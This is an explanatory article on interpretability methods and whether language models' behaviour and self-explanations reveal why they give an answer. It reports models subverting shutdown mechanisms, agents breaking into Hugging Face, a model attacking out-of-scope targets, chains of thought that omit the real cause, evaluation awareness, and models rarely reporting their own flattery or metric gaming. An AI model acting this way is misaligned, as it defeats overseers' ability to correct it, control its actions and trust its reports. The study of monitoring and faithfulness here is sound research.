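# Finding the causes of a language model's answers: what interpretability can show, and how far the comparison with brain imaging holds

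## What a causal reason is, and how a model's internals are read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Repeating this step produces whole answers. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers used in the computation, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Interpretability research studies what these networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Much of the work that examines or alters the computation inside the network is called mechanistic interpretability, though the term is used loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it, ranging from the discovery of causal mechanisms inside a network to any interpretability research. The causal use is the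 most relevant to people who ask why a model gave a particular answer.

A model that normally gets a multiple-choice question right can switch to a wrong option, X, when someone adds the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" above it. When the user asks why it chose X, the model may explain its answer in terms of the subject matter and not mention the expert. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built an experiment on this set-up, running every question with and without the sentence so that there was a known cause to look for.

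"The reason" for the answer X could mean several things here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A causal reason could be something without which the model would not have answered X. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the philosopher David Lewis: an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The expert sentence passes that test. But the steps of the computation between that sentence and the answer are causes too, and Mueller and colleagues call them mediators. In their example, a model that refuses a request may have done so because it computed something like toxicity, or because the request happened to mention a particular demographic group. The request and the refusal look the same either way, but a model of the first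 kind is much more likely to behave sensibly on the next request.

It could also mean a general tendency. "This model follows experts" describes behaviour over many prompts. It can be true without explaining this answer, since the model might have got this question wrong even if the prompt had mentioned no expert.

Or it could mean a justification, a set of considerations that a person would accept as supporting X. A justification can be persuasive even if it played no part in producing the answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. When prompted to pick out evidence-like words before editing, the models gave explanations that were closer to what humans would give but less faithful to what drove the models' decisions.

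### From text to a next-word distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token position then keeps a running vector of its own as the computation passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A standard layer updates it in two steps. The attention step copies information from other positions (in a model that writes text from left to right, only from earlier ones) and adds it to the vector. The second step, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and adds its own result,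 and some of the model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Writing h for the residual stream entering a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the whole update is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This is a large part of why transformers are suited to causal study, since it makes sense to ask what one component contributed and what would have happened if it had contributed something else.

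After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer while processing a given input. Its weights, by contrast, were fixed in training and stay the same from prompt to prompt. In the expert case, the tokens of the added sentence have their own positions and activations. MLPs never mix positions, so the sentence can influence the answer only through attention. Researchers can therefore look for the route by which attention carries information from those positions to the one where the answer is produced, directly or through other positions.

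### Features and circuits

Activations come without labels, and many of the individual numbers in them, called neurons, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look more often at directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. If a direction corresponds to the concept of an expert's opinion, projecting an activation onto that direction gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present.

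A feature is a direction or other unit in the activations that researchers associate with a concept. They disagree about what this association requires. Barez and colleagues want a feature to be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour connected with the concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations as a feature and leave its meaning to be tested. When a paper reports a "deception feature", it helps to check whether the experimenters showed that changing it affects deceptive behaviour or only identified a subspace whose meaning is untested.

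A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular behaviour. It is represented as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. In the best-known example, a model given the text "ABABA" can predict "B" with the help of induction heads. Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others working with them pick up the token that came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this circuit covers only part of the path from input to output. It does not explain how the model detects that the text repeats in pairs, or how it gets from picking up "B" to predicting it.

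Circuit research can also address either a general tendency or a single answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components sufficient to reproduce a capability across a dataset of questions from work that traces how features combined to produce the output for one question. A circuit of the first kind may describe quite well how a model handles cues from experts in general, but researchers need to test it on a user's particular question to learn whether it describes what happened there.

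### Probes, ablation and patching

The least invasive way to study activations is to read them without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher collects layer-12 activations from texts labelled positive or negative and trains a classifier that gets 92% of unseen texts right. This shows that an outside classifier can extract information about sentiment from layer 12, but not that the model uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Elazar and colleagues, cited by Joshi and colleagues, found experimentally that how easily a probe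 could extract a property did not correlate with how important the property was to the model's task.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to intervene, which means deliberately changing an input or an activation to see what changes in the output. Millière and Buckner tie this to the interventionist account of causation in the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed.

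Ablation, the simplest intervention on the inside of a model, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Neuroscientists learn from brain lesions in much the same way. If the model stops following the expert once a certain attention head is removed, the head played some part in that behaviour. But a component often helps encode many things, so removing it disturbs more than the behaviour under study, and other components may compensate for the loss.

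Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation from one run of the model with the matching activation from another. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, the model first processes "The capital of France is", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second run, the model processes "The capital of Germany is". In the third, it processes the Germany prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the matching one from the France run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the swapped activation carried information that matters causally for the answer.

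In the expert case, suppose the corrupted prompt has the expert sentence above the question, and the clean prompt has a harmless sentence there instead. The two sentences have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. We measure the result as the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong option X.

- In the clean run the gap is 4, and the model answers correctly.
- In the corrupted run the gap is -2, and the model answers X.
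- In the third run, on the corrupted prompt with one activation taken from the clean run, the gap is 2.5.

The expert sentence lowered the gap from 4 to -2, a change of 6. The patch raised it to 2.5, a change of 4.5, so it reverses 4.5 / 6 = 75% of the sentence's effect. Since the gap is positive again, the model returns to the right answer. Mueller and colleagues would call the shift of 4.5 the size of that activation's indirect effect, which is the difference in the chosen measure between letting a mediator take its natural value and setting it to another.

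The 75% figure depends on the measure used. If the two options share all the probability, gaps of 4, -2 and 2.5 correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 12% and 92% for the right option, and on that scale the same patch restores about 93% of the effect. Researchers use both measures, so a percentage means little without knowing which one was used. Percentages for different activations also need not add up to 100. An activation a few layers further along the same route might restore 80%, so the 75% does not mean that three quarters of the cause is located at the patched spot and the rest elsewhere.

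### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower level does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to language models, using refusal as an example.

At the level of association, a researcher tests whether certain activations go together with refusing. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, records whether it refused or complied, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict which it did. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal, so that they go together without either causing the other. Probing results belong at this level,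 however accurate the probe.

Ablation and patching belong to the second level. The researcher sets the activations at the layer to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares how often the model refuses with and without the change. A difference is evidence that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because intervening elsewhere might also change refusal. It also doesn't show that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

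Questions at the counterfactual level are about a particular event. For example, if a prompt got past a model's refusal and the model produced something harmful, we can ask what change in its activations would have made it refuse that time. A well-founded answer covers that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

The question "why did the model give this answer?" belongs to this third level, which Joshi and colleagues think is very hard to reach. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened, making the change, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

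On one point this seems too strict. A language model is a computer program, so a researcher who controls the hardware can in principle reproduce a run exactly by using the same weights, prompt and random seed, which leaves no hidden background conditions to infer. Rerunning the model with one activation replaced then shows what the output of that run would have been with the replacement, though Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide. The rerun does not show which concept is responsible for the change. An activation copied from the clean run carries every difference between the two prompts that had reached that point in the model, so the effect could come from the expert's authority or from the mere mention of the letter X. Whether the evidence can single out one such explanation is the problem of identifiability, and exact reruns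 do not solve it. A counterfactual about "deference to the expert" therefore needs further argument, even when the researcher has the weights.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Claims about causes inside a model also use the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues match necessity with ablation as its test, and sufficiency with a patch from a clean run into a corrupted one.

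The second test is weaker than the definition it goes with. In the patched run, the rest of the network still processes the corrupted prompt, so a success shows that the component suffices given everything else the network is doing. That is usually what people want to know, but it doesn't show that the component could do the job alone.

Whether a patch shows sufficiency or necessity also depends on the behaviour being tested. In the worked example, putting a clean activation into the run with the expert sentence restored the right answer. This is evidence that the clean activation is sufficient for answering correctly. It is also evidence that whatever the expert sentence had left at that one spot is necessary for following the expert, because the model stopped following when the patch removed it. A claim that a component is "sufficient" is therefore incomplete unless it names the behaviour.

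Neither property implies the other. Suppose two attention heads both carry the expert's choice to the final position, and either alone is enough to make the answer X. Ablating either one leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still carries the choice. Each head is sufficient in the circumstances, but neither is necessary. Lewis's definition also has trouble with such cases, because the answer would still have been X without the first head's contribution. An investigator who ablates heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the answer. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often claim to have found the mechanism for a behaviour after a successful patch, even though the experiment has ruled out no other pathway.

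### One answer and many

Most published intervention results are averages over a set of prompts, and an average can be accurate without describing any single case. If a patch raises the logit gap by 6 on half of the prompts and doesn't change it on the other half, its average effect is 3, but it doesn't have that effect on any prompt. If it raised the gap by 6 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 6 on the rest, the average would be zero, and the component would look irrelevant even though it affected the gap on every prompt.

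Behavioural data have the same problem. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave models questions together with a claim that some source, such as an expert or a student, had chosen a particular wrong option. GPT-5.4 picked that option in 21.4% of its valid answers, but this figure includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, sometimes by choosing the same option. It switched to the named option on 10.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without the claim. The second figure comes much closer to counting cases in which the claim made the difference, because it compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the claim.

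Even when the model switches its answer to the same question, that does not quite prove that the added sentence caused the switch. Ravikiran and Vohra ran each condition once, and they caution that models served over the internet can give different answers to identical requests. They also did not report how often a correct answer changed to the same wrong option when the added sentence was irrelevant, so some of the switches may be noise. Running one question many times with the expert sentence, and many times with a neutral sentence in its place, gives better evidence about a particular answer. If X comes up in 90 runs out of 100 with the expert sentence and in 5 out of 100 without it, the sentence very probably caused the answer X. If the counts are 60 and 50, the sentence still raises the chance of X somewhat, but in most of the cases where the model said X, it would have said X anyway.

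## The view that behaviour and a model's own words can supply its reasons

Anyone allowed to send prompts to a model can run a question 100 times with the expert sentence and 100 times with a neutral one. On one view, we can find out why a model gave an answer from experiments like this and from what models write about their own reasoning, without looking inside the model.

### Experiments on the prompt

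The experimental half of this view has several strengths. The researcher changes one element of the prompt, leaves the rest alone and runs the same model again. Unlike a human subject, the model doesn't remember earlier trials, so the researcher can repeat the test thousands of times. The method works on models whose developers keep the weights private. It also measures the behaviour people care about, whereas patching experiments often measure a shift in logits that may never change an answer.

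Research on shutdown resistance illustrates how much such experiments can reveal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested thirteen models on a simple task in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism to complete the task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared. The researchers were surprised that models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

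Google DeepMind's interpretability team specialises in looking inside models, but in a brief investigation, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, it made substantial progress using text alone. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a shutdown environment built by Palisade Research and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. To test this explanation, the team stated in the prompt that allowing itself to be shut down had priority, and the model stopped resisting shutdown.

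### What a model's explanations help to predict

Researchers can test a model's account of its own answer by a similar method. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked each model to explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a question that differed in one or two features. It guessed once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

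gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The result also held when the predictors read the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

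This is good evidence that self-explanations carry information, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictor models to the wrong guess. In one question, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died in both versions, a pattern its explanation had left out.

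Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models conceal their use of sensitive characteristics. In a task about predicting incomes, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation differed between the two questions, but no more common when sex, race or age did. They think most of the failures occur because it is hard to put into words how the most relevant factors combine.

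### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is more likely to be part of the cause of an answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the final answer. Attention can then carry information from the chain of thought to the positions where the model computes that answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rank monitoring a model's chain of thought among the most effective ways to oversee current systems. They cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitor on those agents and has since said the monitor would likely have caught them.

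That is a company's judgement of what its own system would have done. Firmer evidence comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI published in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute gave Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often asked for permission first, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those runs, the model had noted in its reasoning text that the messages were automated. An observer who saw only its actions could not have ruled out that it had mistaken an automated reply for a person's consent.

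Monitoring requires less of the text than explanation does, though. A monitor needs some sign of misbehaviour to appear in the text. To explain an answer, the text has to include what caused the answer, and include it because it caused the answer. A thought can come before an action in the text without having produced it. OpenAI had another model read Astra's reasoning and judge whether good behaviour in a test resulted from awareness of being watched, but it cautions that such a judgement is "necessarily not causal".

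### Which input mattered, and by what route

Prompt experiments can show that an input affected a model's answer, but the same result usually fits several explanations of how it did so.

In the shutdown case, clarifying the priority removed the resistance, so the wording of the instructions was a cause. The original wording may have left the model with the wrong idea of which instruction took priority. Or the model may have a general tendency to keep itself running, since that helps with almost any task, but one too weak to outweigh an explicit order. Both accounts predict that the clearer prompt will end the resistance. Their predictions differ in the situations people worry about, such as when a task is much longer or no instruction mentions shutdown.

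Further prompts can narrow the possibilities. If the model resists shutdown in order to finish its task, it should stop resisting when shutdown no longer threatens the task. In the expert case, Ravikiran and Vohra also attributed the same wrong option to a student, which helps to separate the effect of authority from the effect of merely mentioning the letter X. But each new prompt tests only an explanation that somebody has thought of, and only by its effect on the output. Two models could respond alike to every prompt in the experiment and still compute their answers differently.

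The researcher also has to guess which input affected the answer. In the expert experiments this was easy because the experimenters had added the sentence themselves. In a long conversation with a dozen attached documents, there may be thousands of sentences to test. Removing them one at a time would miss redundant causes, just as ablating attention heads one at a time does.

Finally, a prompt experiment measures only how a model behaves in a test. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing different aims. Test behaviour could be misleading even if Astra is not deceptive. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.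 If such awareness affects what a model does, a prompt experiment may correctly identify a cause that operates only in experiments.

### Comparing models' reports with people's

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people can misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

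Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. An outsider can do that too, and in several of their experiments, observers who knew only the situation gave much the same reasons as the people in it. This suggests testing whether a model explains its own answers better than an outsider could.

Mayne and colleagues ran a version of that test, and the models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's subjects. A model's explanation of its own answer helped the predictors more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged access to themselves.

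But the result also has a more modest interpretation, because the same weights produce the answer, the explanation and the answers to the related questions. Suppose a model has learned in training to rely heavily on chest pain. That tendency could shape both its diagnoses and the way it talks about diagnosis, so its explanations would predict its behaviour well even if they didn't draw on the computation that produced this particular diagnosis. A high predictive gain is therefore better evidence about the model's tendencies than about how it reached one answer.

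The experiments on introspection that Eftekharizadeh reviews leave a similar gap. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another equally capable model does, which fits either interpretation. In work published in 2026, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model's self-reports reflected it. This tests access to an internal state more directly, because the experimenter knows what is there. However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed that earlier positive results on introspection fail against baselines that use only the input and against controls with changed labels. A model that can detect an inserted concept may also be unable to report how it reached an ordinary answer. Even for simple addition, a model can describe the method taught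 in schools when its internal computation works differently.

### When the reasoning text leaves the cause out

Similar doubts about chains of thought go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can consistently omit a biasing feature of the prompt that demonstrably drove the answer. Lanham and colleagues changed the text of the chain of thought to test whether the answer depends on it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the work to models trained to reason at length, and found that these models' chains of thought mentioned the use of a hint in only a minority of cases.

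In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra compared with earlier models. Some of OpenAI's tests closely resemble the expert case. The experimenters add something to the prompt, such as a hint, then use a second model to assess from the reasoning whether the addition influenced the answer.

Most of the decrease occurred because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing, which left less evidence to find. In several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. The gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on a patient's opinion about a health question. In both, the added material shifted the distribution of Astra's answers, but its reasoning text gave a rationale that looked independent of that material. In the test with the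 patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A model's private reasoning is evidently not always more candid than what it tells the user.

Astra can also do far more than its predecessors without writing any reasoning, and it is better at controlling what its reasoning text contains when instructed to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It nevertheless concludes that auditors will need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning remains legible.

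Training can make a model's chain of thought a less reliable guide to its behaviour. If developers penalise a model for what appears in its chain of thought, it may learn to omit the incriminating part and continue the behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several threats to monitoring, along with graders that see the reasoning by accident. It adds another threat, rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted.

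Asking models to volunteer the information has not worked well either. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), four models had tools for reporting their own misbehaviour, such as flattering the user or gaming a measure of success. When the tools were optional, the models used them in about 16% of the cases that called for them. They never reported severe misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the tools.

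A model's written reasoning could also disappear. Some experimental models carry out intermediate steps as vectors, without turning them into words, although Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to work this way. Researchers have claimed to read a search process or a scratchpad of calculations in those vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026) trained small models of this type and found similar patterns in control models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. Removing the vectors from one model cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% but barely changed its accuracy on a graph task (97.8% against 98.0%). The patterns were readable in both tasks, so reading them could not show whether the model needed the vectors.

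### The expert-cue study

Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert sentence tested both halves of the behavioural view. It used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The sentence named a wrong option, and adding it raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of around 22%.

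The model was then asked why it had chosen that option. Three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of items, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%. Counting errors are unlikely to explain these low rates, because a search through all 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the automatic detector had missed. Qwen3-8B even mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%). Someone relying on the explanations would almost never have learned about the expert's influence, which removing the sentence and running the questions again would have revealed immediately.

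The models wrote these explanations after answering, with the Qwen models' longer reasoning mode switched off, so the figures do not measure chain-of-thought faithfulness. The figures also do not show whether the computation that writes the explanation uses the cue without naming it, or makes no use of the cue and constructs a plausible story from the question and the answer. The text would look the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

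Each of the three tests had a null control, a comparison case without the claimed cause, to check whether the method gives false positives.

The attribution test looked for a few components that carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top components carried 2.42 times as much of the effect as a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. The study also required a ratio of at least 2 on an independent subset and an effect at least twice as large as its spread. Neither requirement was met: the ratio was 1.85, and the effect was 0.57 times its spread. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so they can rank highly in such a test whether or not they carry the cue.

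In the transport test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing which option the expert names. Copying activations from a control run, in which the expert had named a different option, moved them by 0.189. Almost the whole effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which cue they carried. Part of the problem was that token positions in the two runs did not line up. After a correction for this, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

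**Recovery of a direction.** The main test fitted directions in the activations that distinguish which option the expert had named. It then edited the activation at the position where the model gives its answer, either by erasing the component along the direction or by replacing it with the value it takes when the expert names another option. One control used a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations. Another used a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named. To pass, the cue direction had to have a measurable effect, and the control could reproduce less than half of it:

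|effect of control direction| / |effect of cue direction| < 0.5

Eftekharizadeh set two rules before looking at the test data. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 0.5, and the control's own effect had to be within 0.10 of zero.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations naming the expert | Variation recovered by the directions | Result of the edits |
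|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 93.8% | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 97.2% | About 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 95.5% | About 0.28%, most of it reproduced by scrambled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less | 94.1% | Passed on replacement, with unequal edit sizes |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the most instructive case, the directions recovered the cue almost perfectly, and erasing the component along them had a clearly larger effect than erasing the component along the random direction. With only that control, the study would have reported a positive finding. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carries no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The remainder was only about 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue itself.

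Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when the edit replaced the component, but not when the edit erased it. Even this pass is hard to interpret, because the edit along the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. It may have had a greater effect only because it was larger. The answer under discussion also stayed the same while the expert's choice changed, so the edit may have carried information about whether the expert agreed with that answer, which the design cannot separate from information about which option the expert named.

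Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established", which is a weaker claim than saying the explanation does not use the cue. Each edit in the main test changed one direction at one position, so the cue could have reached the explanation through a different direction, through several positions together, or in a form that no single direction captures. The study also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which may not be the layer where the model uses it.

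Direct attention to the expert sentence seems especially important among these open routes. The sentence was still in the prompt when the model wrote its explanation, so the model could use it without going through the edited position. The failure of that edit is therefore weak evidence that the explanation did not depend on the expert sentence.

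## The view that the mechanism behind an answer can be traced

Eftekharizadeh's main test edited one direction at one position, which left many other routes through the network open. Someone who has a model's weights can in principle follow all of these routes, because they can record every activation at once, change any activation and run the model on any input. Some researchers conclude that they can trace an answer back through the computation to its causes, even when nobody guessed those causes beforehand.

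Barez and colleagues call this approach ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete mechanistic understanding of the network. It goes back to the "Circuits" research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which treated neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah now works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by members of Anthropic's interpretability team, compares this work to biology. Just as evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles, a simple training algorithm produces intricate mechanisms that researchers need new instruments to see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the work urgent because, in Anthropic's summary of his argument, our understanding of AI's inner workings lags far behind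 progress in its capabilities.

A full record of the arithmetic behind one answer would accurately describe its causes, but no person could follow it. The ambitious view is therefore right only if a description short enough for people to understand can still be true to the computation. Not everyone who holds the view takes this for granted. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

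### Finding units that people can read

A short description needs meaningful parts, and single neurons have looked like poor candidates because many respond to unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model that has more concepts to represent than neurons must spread each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

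x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. In October 2023, Anthropic's team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. By mid-2024, researchers had done the same with models of billions of parameters.

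A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't explain how they lead to the activations further on. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a related network called a transcoder, which imitates what an MLP does. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with a few active features in between. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

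features at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, and the matrices E and D (the encoder and decoder) hold the learned weights. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The team trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

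### Building an attribution graph

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a "replacement model" that has readable features instead of MLP neurons. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token on half of these prompts can't be used directly to explain the original's answers.

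To explain one answer, the team corrects the replacement model for that prompt. At each layer and position, they measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output, and add it back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the features are, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

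With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on the next becomes linear, and the team can compute the strength of each link:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

In this formula, s is the source feature, t is the target feature and a(s) is how active the source was on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) adds up the direct paths from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads, whether they stay at one position or pass through the fixed attention patterns. It excludes paths that run through another feature, because separate links cover those. The total input to the target, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming links.

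For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, giving the link between them a strength of 1.5. A "state" feature contributes another 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.4. The total is 2.5, so if the threshold is 1.2, the "Texas" feature is active. "Dallas" supplied 60% of its input, but without "Dallas" the total would be 1.0, below the threshold, and "Texas" would switch off completely. A link's strength measures how much a source contributed, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing that source.

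The full attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the team prunes the graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the size of each link, ignoring its sign, and rescale the links entering each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its links, so a path with links of 0.6 and 0.5 has an influence of 0.3. If A is now the matrix of rescaled links, the influence over paths of every length is

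B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles, by hand. The simple diagrams in Anthropic's papers show these groups, so they depend on human judgement as well as on the calculation.

### Testing the graph in the original model

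The links describe the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the team intervenes in it. They typically push a group of features to the opposite of its normal value, then check whether other groups and the final output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

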